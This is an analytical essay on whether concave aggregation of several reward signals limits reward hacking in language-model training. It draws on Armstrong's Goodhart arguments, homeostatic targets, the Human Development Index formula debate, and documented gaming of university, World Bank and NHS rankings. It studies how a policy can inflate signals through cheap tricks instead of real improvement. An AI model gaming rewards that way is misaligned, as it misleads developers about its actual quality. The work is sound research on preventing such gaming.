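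Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example gives more support to the fourth premise. A student can study, which raises both the test score and the homework score, or can cheat on either one separately. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to one. Cheating is the quicker way to raise either score alone. But matching an hour of study takes 80 minutes of cheating, 40 for each score, so a teacher who balances the two scores can still get the student to study. If cheating added 5 points an hour, it would match the hour of study in 48 minutes, and no grading scheme of this kind would get the student to study.

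Honest work only has to take less effort than faking all the signals it would raise, even if a trick could raise any one of them with less. With twenty signals, work that raises every one of them can compete with separate tricks that are each up to twenty times as efficient at raising a single signal. This seems to me a better reason for using many signals than anything about the shape of the aggregation rule.

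 It also depends on the third premise, since a single trick that raises all twenty signals has the same advantage.

When a language model is trained with a KL penalty, moving the policy entirely to a kind of response that the starting model gave with probability $q$ incurs a penalty of $\lambda \log(1/q)$. The penalty is therefore smaller for a trick that appeared in one response in a hundred (4.6λ) than for a sound solution that appeared in one in ten thousand (9.2λ). Yuan and colleagues likewise warn that a fixed aggregation rule can steer training towards easier or more frequent rewards even when every reward is meaningful.

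### Armstrong's case for diminishing returns

Some researchers have defended diminishing returns on other grounds. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people optimize for it. He imagines a robot on a row of three squares. Standing on one of the two end squares earns it a reward of 1 per turn, but it never learns which one. It gives the left square a 50.1% chance of being the rewarded one and the right square 49.9%. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever.

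Armstrong argues that this policy is not a mistake, though it looks like a disaster for anyone who wanted the robot on the right. Someone who cared only about the right square, and did not know in advance which square would get the higher probability, would still prefer this policy to alternating, because alternating wastes turns in the middle. He thinks the result looks wrong because human preferences are not linear. For example, having some friendship and some fun is better than having twice as much friendship and no fun.

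He then adds mild diminishing returns. After $n$ turns on a square, the next turn there gives a reward of $1/(\log n + 1)$, which is 1 after one turn and 0.18 after a hundred. The best policy now visits both squares infinitely often, for any discounting of future rewards and any probabilities above zero.

The robot can try both squares infinitely often and still take a very long time to try the second one. If it gives the left square a probability of 90%, and crossing carries no penalty, it first tries the right square after about 3,000 turns. At 99%, it takes about $10^{42}$ turns. With a return of $1/n$, those figures would fall to 9 and 99. Whether diminishing returns limit gaming within a realistic training run therefore depends on how quickly they diminish.

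Armstrong concludes that there is no need to fear Goodhart effects unduly if four conditions hold:

1. The AI maximizes a probability-weighted mix of the candidate reward functions, not just the likeliest one.
2. The ideal reward function is among the candidates, and its probability is not unfairly low.
3. The reward functions are on a common scale.
4. If the ideal reward has diminishing returns, the learning process includes them.

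He thinks the second condition is the hardest to ensure. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* disputes the approach more broadly, arguing that a probability-weighted mix does not fully solve even the mildest form of the problem.

His second and third conditions resemble the premises about coverage and scales. But none of his conditions corresponds to the premise about faking, because his robot really is on the square it is rewarded for occupying. His argument supports diminishing returns as a more accurate description of what people want, but it gives no reason to expect diminishing returns to protect a signal that a policy can inflate.

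In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Armstrong points out that a proxy can also err in the safe direction. If the true goal is average welfare and the proxy is the welfare of the worst-off person, the proxy is more concave than the goal, so optimizing it hard could raise the goal faster than the proxy. By the same reasoning, a concave reward could understate real gains.

Commenters on the essay raised two objections that limit how far this helps. First, unless outcomes are uncertain, maximizing a quantity and maximizing its logarithm lead to the same actions, so a difference in growth rates may not matter. Second, people usually choose a proxy, such as GDP, because it is measurable and has correlated with the goal so far, rather than construct one by applying a nonlinear function to a goal they can already measure. Applying such a function to GDP does not repair its connection with human flourishing.

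Strong concavity can also sacrifice a lot of value for a small gain in the lowest signal. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong considers an AI that maximizes the minimum over several possible utility functions. If one essential variable is already below its threshold, the AI would give up almost any amount of value elsewhere for a tiny chance of raising that variable. Similarly, in the two-signal model, if raising signal 2 by one point took 400 units through improvement and 800 through gaming, maximizing the minimum would still put 11.97 of the 12 units into signal 2 and raise it by 0.03.

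### Targets instead of maxima

In December 2025, Roland Pihlakas, an independent alignment researcher, published a research agenda built around concave objectives. It draws partly on the economics of diminishing returns and partly on homeostasis, the way living things keep variables such as temperature within a healthy range. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, a January 2025 essay, he argues that too much of such a variable is harmful in itself. Eating twice as much does not make up for having nothing to drink.

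He suggests penalizing the squared distance from a target for each objective, which gives a reward such as

$$-\sum_i w_i\,(x_i - t_i)^2,$$

where $t_i$ is the target for objective $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The value of a further gain falls to zero at the target and is negative beyond it. An AI that has met all its targets has no reason to do more. Pihlakas argues that having many objectives increases gaming only when they are unbounded and the designer adds them up linearly.

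Unlike logarithms, targets bound the amount of gaming. If both signals in the two-signal model have a target of 5, the optimizer spends about 3.5 on gaming signal 1 and 8.5 on improving signal 2. With a budget above 20, it spends 4 and 16, then stops. But if faking signal 2 takes only 1 unit of the budget per point, the optimizer reaches both targets by spending 8 on gaming, then stops without having improved anything.

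Pihlakas lists several difficulties himself. Designers may set the wrong targets, and other people could manipulate an AI by pushing one of its variables far out of range. An objective that the AI cannot achieve becomes what he calls a "negative utility monster", which takes up all the AI's attention because it is always the furthest from its target. The AI would need a way to give up on it. Some choices are all-or-nothing, so the AI cannot balance them. And an AI that kept its objectives as even as possible at every moment might waste its time running back and forth between food and water.

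He also warns that the way designers divide up an objective can make gaming possible again. Under a squared penalty, an error of 10 on one measure adds 100, while ten errors of 1 on separate measures add 10 in total. A large harm spread over many measures could therefore receive a small penalty.

Pihlakas and his collaborators tested language models in simple environments with several objectives and found that the models could slip into maximizing without limit. This does not show what training on a concave reward would do, but it suggests that models start out with little tendency to balance objectives.

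### When there is no good compromise

The argument also assumes that some response does reasonably well on every signal. Suppose a policy can produce only three kinds of response, which score (9, 1), (1, 9) and (c, c) on two signals. The aggregation rule determines how large c must be for the compromise (c, c) to win.

| Rule | The compromise wins if c is above |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5 |
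| Power mean with p = 0.5 | 4 |
| Geometric mean | 3 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.8 |
| Minimum | 1 |

If the best available compromise is (2.5, 2.5), an extreme still has a higher geometric mean. A policy might produce the two extremes equally often. Its average score would be 5 on both signals, so a developer who looked only at the averages would miss the imbalance in each output.

Optimization researchers describe the same problem with the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no signal can rise without another falling. Good compromises exist if the frontier bulges outward, but if it bends inward, they are worse than a straight line between the extremes would suggest. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, explains that a weighted sum finds only the endpoints of an inward-bent frontier. Chiu (2025), in *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated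 Treatment Effects*, multiplies two objectives together and notes that this still misses some points on such a frontier. The survey describes a worst-case rule, related to the minimum, that can reach every part of the frontier, but the rule's sharp corners slow down training methods that rely on smooth slopes.

When good compromises exist, a concave rule may be unnecessary. Armstrong gives his robot an extra square that yields 0.7 if the left-hand reward is the correct one and 0.5 if the other is. Under the original probabilities, this square is worth 0.60 per turn, against 0.501 for the left square. The robot goes to the extra square and stays, even though it is maximizing a plain weighted sum.

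*Fat Tails Discourage Compromise* (2024) connects the shape of the frontier to how common extreme scores are. If options have normally distributed scores on two traits, very high scores are rare and the frontier bulges outward. If the scores are lognormal, meaning their logarithms are normally distributed, a few options score extremely high on one trait and the frontier bends inward.

For example, when two traits are independent, an extreme option that is 3 standard deviations above average on one trait and average on the other is as rare as a compromise that is 2.12 standard deviations above average on both. With normal scores, the compromise has the higher total, 4.24 against 3. With lognormal scores, the extreme does, with $e^3 + e^0 = 21.1$ against $2e^{2.12} = 16.7$. For options only one standard deviation out, the compromise would have the higher total in both cases. With lognormal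 scores, then, extremes overtake compromises as selection gets stronger, which is also when gaming tends to get worse.

A concave rule can undo this. Taking logarithms turns the lognormal scores into normal ones, so the rule favors the compromise again. One commenter on the essay suggested more generally that a nonlinear utility function might remove the fat tail. But logarithms are not enough for every distribution. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* puts the switch from compromises to extremes at exponential tails, where the probability of a score falls by a constant factor with each extra point. If scores follow a power law, their logarithms have exponential tails. A sum of logarithms is then on the borderline, and it favors extremes if the scores have even heavier tails.

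The same essay describes a worse case, in which a single score is the sum of something valuable and something worthless. If the worthless part has the heavier tail, strong selection on the score selects almost entirely for that part, and the expected gain in value falls to zero. Taking the logarithm of the score does not help, because it leaves the responses in the same order. A concave rule can only reduce how much that score counts relative to the other signals.

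## Hidden trade-offs in the Human Development Index

How much a concave rule reduces a score's influence depends on where that score's scale begins. The argument for self-limiting gaming assumes that a low score on one signal means roughly what it means on another. The best-documented test of this assumption is in development economics. In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) switched its Human Development Index, which ranks countries on health, education and income, from an arithmetic mean to a geometric mean. Economists found that an extra year of life now counted for much less in the poorest countries.

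### The change of formula

The index combines life expectancy at birth (LE), schooling (S) and national income per person (Y). UNDP first turns each into a score between 0 and 1, using fixed lower and upper bounds called goalposts:

$$I_{LE} = \frac{LE - LE_{min}}{LE_{max} - LE_{min}}, \qquad I_Y = \frac{\ln Y - \ln Y_{min}}{\ln Y_{max} - \ln Y_{min}}$$

The schooling score $I_S$ has the same form as the first of these. Income enters as a logarithm to reflect diminishing returns. Before 2010 the index was the arithmetic mean of the three scores. UNDP's *Technical note 1. Calculating the Human Development Index* defines the new version as their geometric mean:

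$$H_{old} = \tfrac{1}{3}(I_{LE} + I_S + I_Y), \qquad H_{new} = (I_{LE} \cdot I_S \cdot I_Y)^{1/3}$$

The 2010 report used these goalposts, with two measures of schooling that UNDP combines into one score.

| | Lower goalpost | Upper goalpost |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 20 years | 83.2 years (Japan) |
| Average years of schooling | 0 | 13.2 (United States, 2000) |
| Expected years of schooling | 0 | 20.6 (Australia, 2002) |
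| Income per person | $163 (Zimbabwe, 2008) | $108,211 (United Arab Emirates, 1980) |

UNDP switched mainly because an arithmetic mean treats the three scores as perfect substitutes. It wanted an index that captured "how well rounded a country's performance is" (2010 report, quoted in Anand's 2018 *Recasting Human Development Measures*) and directly reflected poor performance in any dimension. Anand, an economist who thinks UNDP should go back to the arithmetic mean, replies that poor performance had always lowered the index.

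UNDP also gave reasons for the lower goalposts, which Zambrano (2013) sets out in *An axiomatization of the human development index*. The life expectancy minimum of 20 years was based on historical evidence. The schooling minimum was zero because societies can subsist without formal education. The income minimum of $163 was the lowest any country had ever recorded, set by Zimbabwe only two years earlier.

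### What an extra year of life is worth

Under the arithmetic mean, one more year of life expectancy adds the same amount to every country's index, $1/(3 \times 63.2)$, or about 0.0053. Differentiating the geometric mean gives

$$\frac{\partial H_{new}}{\partial LE} = \frac{H_{new}}{3\,(LE - LE_{min})}.$$

Because the numerator is the index itself, the gain from an extra year of life expectancy now depends on the country's schooling and income. In Zimbabwe, which had a life expectancy of 47 and an index of 0.14, an extra year added 0.0017 to the index, about a third of what it would have added under the arithmetic mean. In Qatar, which had a life expectancy of 76 and an index of 0.80, it added 0.0048.

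Dividing this by the corresponding expression for income gives the number of dollars per person that would make up for losing a year of life expectancy. Much of the formula cancels, leaving

$$V_{new} = Y \cdot \frac{\ln(Y/Y_{min})}{LE - LE_{min}}, \qquad V_{old} = Y \cdot \frac{\ln(Y_{max}/Y_{min})}{LE_{max} - LE_{min}}.$$

With the 2010 goalposts, $V_{old}$ is 10.3% of income in every country. $V_{new}$ varies widely between countries, even as a share of income. The table uses the figures for Argentina and Qatar from UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components* (2010).

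| Country | Income per person | Value of a year, arithmetic mean | Value of a year, geometric mean | Geometric, as share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | $176 | $18 | $0.50 | 0.3% |
| Liberia | $320 | $33 | $5.51 | 1.7% |
| Argentina | $14,603 | $1,501 | $1,179 | 8.1% |
| Qatar | $79,426 | $8,166 | $8,778 | 11.1% |

*Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) reports that the switch to the geometric mean lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of the 169 countries in the index. The value falls wherever a country's income score is below its life-expectancy score, because $V_{new}/V_{old} = I_Y/I_{LE}$.

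He also warned that a country's index could rise with even slight economic growth while its health system collapsed. If Zimbabwe's life expectancy fell from 47 to 37, a rise in income from $176 to about $184 per person, less than 5%, would offset the effect on the index under the geometric mean. Under the arithmetic mean with the same goalposts, income would have to nearly triple, to about $492.

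In *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world's worst Human Development Index?*, Ravallion acknowledges that Zimbabwe is an extreme case. He calculates that to match the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the next country up, Zimbabwe would need a life expectancy of 154 years, or 41 years of schooling, or an income of $240. He doubts that UNDP meant to tell Zimbabweans to forget about health care and schooling for now, since it had argued in its reports for two decades that growth was not enough.

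But the geometric mean was working as intended. It gives the most credit for improving the lowest score, and Zimbabwe's income score was only 0.01, against 0.43 for life expectancy. That 0.01 mostly reflects UNDP's choice to set the bottom of the income scale at Zimbabwe's own income in its worst year. Although all three measures were scaled from 0 to 1, a low score did not mean the same thing on each.

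### UNDP's defence

Francisco Rodríguez, who headed research at UNDP's Human Development Report Office, defended the new formula in December 2010 with the example of a country hit by an HIV epidemic. He argued that the country should put more emphasis on health than before, but under perfect substitution it would get the same credit for improving health however bad health became.

His example does work within a single country. If Zimbabwe's life expectancy fell to 37 and nothing else changed, the credit for an extra year would rise from 0.0017 to 0.0023, but that is still less than half the 0.0053 that the arithmetic mean gives, because the low income score still reduces it.

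Rodríguez also argued that the index measures capabilities, meaning the range of lives people can lead, rather than welfare. In his view, income adds almost nothing to capabilities once people have the basics, so the gap between Zimbabwe and Qatar mainly shows how little an extra dollar adds to capabilities in Qatar.

Ravallion calculated that a year of life was worth over 17,000 times as much in Qatar, the richest country, as in Zimbabwe, the poorest. A factor of about 450 comes from the difference in income and would also be there under the old formula, because both formulas take the logarithm of income. The geometric mean multiplies the gap by a further 39. Zambrano likewise finds that the logarithm explains considerably more of the variation between rich and poor countries than the geometric mean does.

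But the logarithm cannot explain why the credit for a year of life itself fell, a point Ravallion pressed in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*. He agreed that perfect substitution had been a flaw but objected that fixing it did not require a geometric mean. Ravallion (2010), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, had already argued that a different rule could avoid most of the troubling trade-offs while still limiting substitution.

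He preferred a rule that the economist Satya Chakravarty had proposed in 2003. It applies a concave function to each score and then averages the results, so a low income score does not reduce the credit for a longer life.

### Better trade-offs, worse rankings

Zambrano found that the arithmetic and geometric means rank countries almost identically. The rank correlation was 0.9991, where 1 means identical order, and only four countries moved by more than five places. Liberia fell from 155th under the arithmetic mean to 162nd under the geometric mean, while Cameroon, whose scores were more even, rose from 137th to 131st. He considers the geometric ranking more sensible in these cases because it penalizes low and uneven achievement.

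Changing the formula can therefore leave a ranking nearly the same while greatly changing the credit for further improvements. This matters for training, where the policy keeps changing. Two aggregation rules that rank a sample of responses almost identically could still push the policy in quite different directions, so a developer who compares only the rankings might wrongly conclude that the choice of rule hardly matters.

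*The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* (Zambrano, 2017) compares the 2010 Human Development Index with Chakravarty's alternatives. Zambrano finds that Chakravarty's indices clearly have more sensible trade-offs but the Human Development Index produces more sensible rankings, which he calls a paradox. "Sensible" here means closer to what the index is supposed to measure, which is partly a matter of judgement. UNDP published an earlier version of the comparison, *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* (Zambrano, 2011), as background research for its own report.

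He proposes identifying and removing the assumptions behind the odd trade-offs and rankings, then asking the public what the trade-offs should be. This resembles Munda and Nardo's advice to set the weights in a sum by asking directly about trade-offs. The approach does not rely on a well-chosen curve alone to determine the trade-offs.

### Must a year of life count equally everywhere?

Anand's objection is more basic than Ravallion's. He holds that an extra year of life should have the same value in every country, whatever its income or schooling, and that it did in the old index but does not in the new one.

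In *On Human Development Indicators*, a discussion paper for UNDP, Fleurbaey (2018) answers by separating the question of how much a year adds to a particular life from the question of whose life a decision-maker should extend first. People would rather live an extra year in good health and comfort than in sickness and poverty, so a measure of how well a life goes should give more credit for the first kind of year. A decision-maker can still give priority to the worse off while accepting that an extra year adds less to their lives.

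Fleurbaey applies this to countries by treating each country's index as one input to an assessment of the whole world. If that assessment gives enough extra weight to countries that are doing badly, an extra year in Zimbabwe may matter more for the world than one in Italy, even if it adds less to the country's index. He concedes that UNDP publishes only the country figures and not the world assessment, which encourages readers to treat the list as a statement of priorities.

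This is a good answer to the claim that every year must count equally, but a weaker answer to Ravallion's example, in which one government weighs its own citizens' health against their income. Even if a year of life is worth less in poverty, that doesn't mean it is worth only 50 cents, and the priority the rest of the world gives Zimbabwe doesn't change the trade-off within the country's own index.

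### The floor sets the trade-off

Under the arithmetic mean, $V_{old}$ depends on the distance between the upper and lower goalposts. Zambrano notes that a year of life used to count for as much as ten months of schooling only because schooling varied over a narrower range. Under the geometric mean, $V_{new}$ no longer depends on the upper goalposts, which he counts as an advantage, but it does depend on how far a country is above each lower goalpost.

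In the 2011 report, UNDP lowered the income floor from $163 to $100. This change alone, applied to the 2010 figures, raises Zimbabwe's income score from 0.012 to 0.081 and nearly doubles its index. The value of a year of life rises from $0.50 to $3.68 in Zimbabwe, but by only 11% in Argentina. Zambrano's remark that small changes to the floors make little difference in practice is therefore fair for most countries, but not for one close to a floor.

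Zimbabwe was no longer among the bottom four countries in UNDP's *Human Development Index trends, 1980–2011* (2011). The lower floor may not fully explain this change, since UNDP also revises its data. In a later note on Zimbabwe, UNDP (2014) warned readers not to compare that year's values and ranks with those in earlier reports.

Moving the life-expectancy floor has a similar effect. Anand suggests 40 years as a reasonable minimum for an arithmetic index. If UNDP used 40 instead of 20 in the geometric version, a year of life in Zimbabwe would be worth almost four times as much relative to income. Someone who wanted the index to reward health more could raise the floor without changing the formula or the equal weights.

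The floors therefore need their own justification. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2020 technical notes* (2020) call them "natural zeros". Fleurbaey argues that under a geometric mean, a natural zero should strictly be a level so catastrophic that nothing else matters. An extremely short life expectancy or an income below subsistence might qualify. Zero years of school does not, he argues, because people who cannot read can still have fairly rich lives and almost everyone learns something from their family. He would set the schooling floor at a negative number of years.

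He also thinks critics should not exaggerate the sensitivity near a floor. If two scores are 0.5 and the third is at least 0.02, a small gain on the third adds less than three times its size to the geometric mean. But Zimbabwe's income score was below that, and a small gain on it added almost four times its size. Under the arithmetic mean, the same gain would add one third of its size.

If any score is zero, the geometric mean is zero. Anand gives the example of a country with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0. Raising the first score to 0.8 lifts the arithmetic mean from 0.3 to 0.4 but leaves the geometric mean at zero. In a related index of gender inequality, UNDP avoided such zeros by recording countries with no women in parliament as having 0.1%. Anand asks why it chose 0.1% and not 0.01%. In a geometric mean of three numbers, replacing 0.1% with 0.01% would cut the result by more than half.

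Amartya Sen, the economist whose work inspired the index, pointed out to Anand that replacing zeros in this way also makes the mean jump. The mean falls as a score approaches zero, then rises suddenly when the score reaches zero and is replaced. If a developer replaced zeros in a reward with 0.1, a response that scored 0 on a signal would get a higher reward than one that scored 0.05.

### Reward scores without a natural zero

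A developer who takes a geometric mean of reward-model scores also has to choose floors, with less guidance than UNDP has. Economists can debate how much income a person needs to survive, but a reward model's zero is arbitrary. Anand quotes Sabina Alkire and James Foster, who designed a related index for UNDP, as warning that a geometric mean's sensitivity to low values becomes a problem when data "do not have a natural zero".

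For two reward scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ with floors $z_1$ and $z_2$, a small gain on the first is worth

$$\frac{r_2 - z_2}{r_1 - z_1}$$

times as much as the same gain on the second. Suppose a response scores 3 for correctness, with a floor of 0, and 1.1 for style. If the developer sets the style floor at 1, the response is only 0.1 above it. Correctness could then fall from 3 to 2 and a rise in style from 1.1 to 1.15 would make up for it. With a style floor of 0, style would have to rise to 1.65. The first floor makes it eleven times as cheap to trade away correctness, though both reward models and the response are the same.

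Training would then favor whichever signal was near its floor. If that signal is also easy to game, the concave rule increases the reward for gaming it, just as slight economic growth could hide a collapse in health in Zimbabwe's HDI score. Careful weighting does not remove the problem, which arose in the HDI even though UNDP weighted its three dimensions equally throughout.

UNDP applies one set of floors to every country, but the arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores can differ from prompt to prompt. A fixed floor may therefore be far below a mediocre answer to one question and just below an equally mediocre answer to another. The trade-off between correctness and style would then vary across prompts for reasons unrelated to quality, unless the developer measured each score against a reference value for its own prompt.

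## How rankings with different formulas were gamed

Investigators have documented in detail how several rankings were gamed. Two of them, the U.S. News ranking of American universities and the World Bank's Doing Business index, added up weighted scores. The star ratings of the English health service were closer to a non-compensatory rule, because an organization that badly missed one important target got the lowest rating whatever else it did.

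### Columbia University and U.S. News

U.S. News based 20% of its 2022 ranking on a survey in which university leaders rated other institutions, and 80% on figures that the universities compile themselves. Columbia University came 2nd, up from 18th in 1988. To find out why, a mathematics professor there compared the university's figures with data it had published elsewhere or filed with the government (Thaddeus, 2022, *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking*). Four figures about students and faculty didn't match, and every discrepancy favored Columbia.

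| Indicator | Weight | Columbia's figure | Thaddeus's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with under 20 students | 8% for all class-size data | 82.5% | 62.7–66.9% |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 3% | 100% | At most 96% |
| Share of faculty who are full-time | 1% | 96.5% | 74.1% |
| Students per faculty member | 1% | 6 | 8 to 11 |

For class sizes he used Columbia's public course directory, which lists each class's enrollment. The directory doesn't show which advanced classes included undergraduates, so he calculated the percentage twice, first assuming that none of them did and then that all of them did. Neither result came near 82.5%. The figures for full-time faculty differed because Columbia reported 173 part-time faculty outside medicine to U.S. News and 1,662 to the government.

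Spending per student carried another 10% of the weight. Columbia told the government that it spent $3.1 billion a year on instruction, more than Harvard, Yale and Princeton combined. In its own financial statements, it reported about $2.1 billion for instruction and $1.2 billion for patient care, a category missing from the government filing. Thaddeus concluded that Columbia had reported much of its patient care spending to the government as instruction. Spending labeled as instruction helped the ranking most, because U.S. News counted research spending only in proportion to the share of students who were undergraduates, about a third at Columbia.

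Graduation rates made up 22.6% of the U.S. News score, and Columbia reported them accurately. But U.S. News excluded transfer students, who made up over 30% of Columbia's incoming undergraduates in 2020. Among students who entered in 2012–13, 85% of transfers graduated within six years, compared with 96% of other students. Including transfers would have lowered Columbia's overall rate to 92% and its rank on that measure from 6th to 26th. Thaddeus suspects that the exclusion encouraged Columbia to admit more transfer students and give them less financial aid, though he concedes that causation is hard to prove.

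Columbia withheld its data from the next ranking and reviewed its methods. Columbia University's *Provost Mary Boyce Announces Release of Two Common Data Sets* (2022) reports that 57% of classes had fewer than 20 students in fall 2021, below even Thaddeus's range, and that 95.3% of full-time faculty had the highest degree in their field. The university attributed the old figures to outdated or incorrect methods, so those figures alone do not prove deliberate fraud.

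U.S. News ranked Columbia anyway, in 18th place. According to The Daily Beast's *Columbia University Tumbles Down US News and World Report's Rankings*, U.S. News used federal data, its survey of university leaders and, where it had no outside data, values it assigned itself. The fall from 2nd to 18th therefore doesn't measure how much the false figures had raised Columbia's rank. In 2025, Columbia agreed to pay $9 million to settle claims, made on behalf of about 22,000 students, that the inflated ranking had let it overcharge them, Stempel reported for Reuters.

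A more recent case comes from India, where the education ministry's National Institutional Ranking Framework also weights several scores. The Siasat Daily's *AMU manipulated its placement records to boost ranking* (2026) relays an investigation by *The Leaflet* into law graduates of Aligarh Muslim University. The university reported that 182 of its 218 graduates in 2023–24 had found jobs, with the same median salary as in the years before and after. Freedom-of-information requests produced figures for its two smaller campuses, which had 95 graduates and one confirmed job between them. Even if every main-campus graduate had found work, the total would have been 124, or 133 counting nine others waiting to hear from a law firm.

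The university scored 93.26 out of 100 for graduate outcomes, well above the country's top four law schools, but it scored below them on teaching, research and reputation. Graduate outcomes count for 14–16% of the overall score. The university ranked 9th overall in 2025.

### Doing Business

The Doing Business index ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. It took a simple average of scores in ten areas, including starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. The pressure to change the figures came from inside the organization that published them.

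*World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* summarizes what investigators found about the 2018 edition. Days before publication, China ranked 85th, and attempts to raise its rank, including adding Hong Kong's data to its scores, had failed. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, became directly involved, according to the investigators, and the scores for starting a business, legal rights in getting credit, and paying taxes changed. CNN's *Investigation finds World Bank leaders pushed staffers to boost rankings* adds that she pressed the team to change either the methodology or particular data points. Georgieva said she fundamentally disagreed with the findings about her role.

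The investigators came from WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank had hired. They describe tension around the 2018 edition, when the Bank was seeking larger contributions from its members and China was worried about how the Bank would recalculate ownership shares.

Internal complaints revealed the irregularities in June 2020. Managers paused the index and reviewed five years of reports, and the World Bank's *Statement December 16, 2020* (2020) announced corrections for four countries. NorvanReports' *World Bank Group to discontinue 'Doing Business' report* names them as China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. The Bank's board released WilmerHale's report in September 2021, and the Bank ended the index.

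### The English star ratings

From 2001 to 2005, organizations in the English National Health Service (NHS) received a yearly rating of zero to three stars. Each rating used about 50 measures, divided into a few key targets and a wider "balanced scorecard" (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *What's Measured Is What Matters*).

*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) gives the rules for rating ambulance services. The hardest key target was to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes. In 2004–05, a service that reached fewer than 75% got two penalty points, and one that reached fewer than 65% got six. Four points meant one star and six meant none. Good performance elsewhere could not cancel these points, so a service at 64% would get no stars even if it was excellent in every other respect. Unlike a pure minimum, the rule also added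 up smaller failures, which made it less strict in one way and harsher in another.

A zero rating had serious consequences. In the first year, six of the twelve chief executives of zero-rated hospitals lost their jobs.

Reported performance improved a great deal, mainly where the ratings rewarded it.

| Ambulance standard | Role in the ratings | Services meeting it, 2000–01 | Services meeting it, 2004–05 |
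|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 of 32 | 26 of 31 |
| 95% of life-threatening calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Key target | 19 of 32 | 25 of 31 |
| 95% of other calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Scorecard until 2004 | 13 of 32 | 7 of 31, in the six months after the target lapsed |
| 75% of other calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 of 32 | 1 of 31 |

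Hospitals improved too. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments. By the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did, although more people were using the departments. By March 2003, waits of over a year for planned admission had almost disappeared in England. In the UK countries without star ratings, the share of waiting patients who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

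Patient surveys show a smaller improvement. The share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours in the emergency department rose from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% in 2004–05. The official figure for 2004–05 was 96%.

Some of that gap may reflect faulty memories, but hospitals certainly gamed the target. Bevan and Hood report that some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring waiting times. Others kept patients in ambulances outside until they were sure they could see them within four hours. A related target allowed at most 12 hours between an emergency admission and a hospital bed, and some hospitals met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

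The best numbers on gaming come from ambulance services. The Commission for Health Improvement, an NHS inspectorate, plotted how many calls each service had answered at each response time. Normally the number declines gradually as times get longer. At some services it peaked at 8 minutes and then dropped sharply, as if staff had rewritten times slightly over 8 minutes. To test this, the inspectors fitted a line to the number of calls answered in the minute before the 8-minute limit and used it to predict the number in the minute after. At most of the services they judged suspicious, the recorded number fell outside the 95% prediction interval.

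The inspectors found such "corrections" in about a third of ambulance services. They estimated that even the most dramatic ones had improved performance by at most 6%, against total improvements of up to 20%. Rewritten times therefore did not account for most of the gain at the services that improved most. Some of that gain could still have come from how services defined a life-threatening call, which the government left to local discretion. Services put anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of emergency calls in that category. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues reclassified calls to fit the response time, but the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once.

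The ratings ended in 2005, but the 8-minute target stayed and the rewriting of times continued. Control-room staff at Wiltshire's ambulance service altered the times of nearly 600 life-threatening calls and nearly 90 less urgent ones between April 2005 and July 2006. Inspectors had named the service among the worst offenders up to three years earlier.

### Comparing the formulas

These cases don't show that one formula produces more gaming than another, because nobody assigned the formulas at random and the rankings also differed in the consequences of a bad result. English managers could lose their jobs, and that threat alone might explain both the real gains and the gaming. Wales had the same 8-minute target from 1999 and did not meet it, but it had no published ratings, so the contrast with England is mostly evidence about publicity and sanctions.

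The most useful evidence would compare gaming in the same institutions before and after a change from a weighted sum to a concave rule, but none of these cases does. The ambulance figures come closest because they follow the same services as targets gained or lost importance, though they track reported performance rather than gaming. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, by Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), examined how gaming varied over time in four organizations. All four faced a single six-hour target, so the study doesn't compare ways of combining targets.

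We also cannot compare the amount of detected gaming across rankings, because investigators could check some rankings' data more thoroughly than others. Thaddeus could check class sizes only because Columbia published its course directory, and he had no outside data for about 20% of the ranking's weight. The ambulance test could detect a sharp break at 8 minutes but not false times spread more evenly. Bevan and Hood describe an "audit hole" in the English system, where nobody systematically checked the data behind the ratings. National auditors found that nine NHS organizations had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records, but five of these cases had surfaced only because of outside pressure. A later spot check of 41 organizations found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three.

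### What a concave rule would discourage

In these cases, people gamed rankings by shifting effort towards the indicators that counted most, altering the measurements, or lobbying to change the formula. Diminishing returns affect each tactic differently.

The OECD handbook's examples suggest that concave formulas are most useful against shifting effort from one indicator to another, as long as the formula includes the neglected indicator. One English hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the ratings did not count, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. No curve applied to the existing indicators would have given the hospital a reason to protect those patients.

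When someone alters a measurement, the effect of a concave rule depends on which score they inflate. Suppose a university's class-size score is its share of small classes, with a weight of 8%, and all its other scores are 0.9. The table shows how much the university would gain by reporting Columbia's 0.825 instead of 0.57, and how much it would gain by exaggerating one of its 0.9 scores with the same weight.

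| Rule | Gain from reporting 0.825 instead of 0.57 | Gain from reporting 1.0 instead of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted arithmetic mean | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 0.026 | 0.007 |
| Minimum | 0.255 | 0 |

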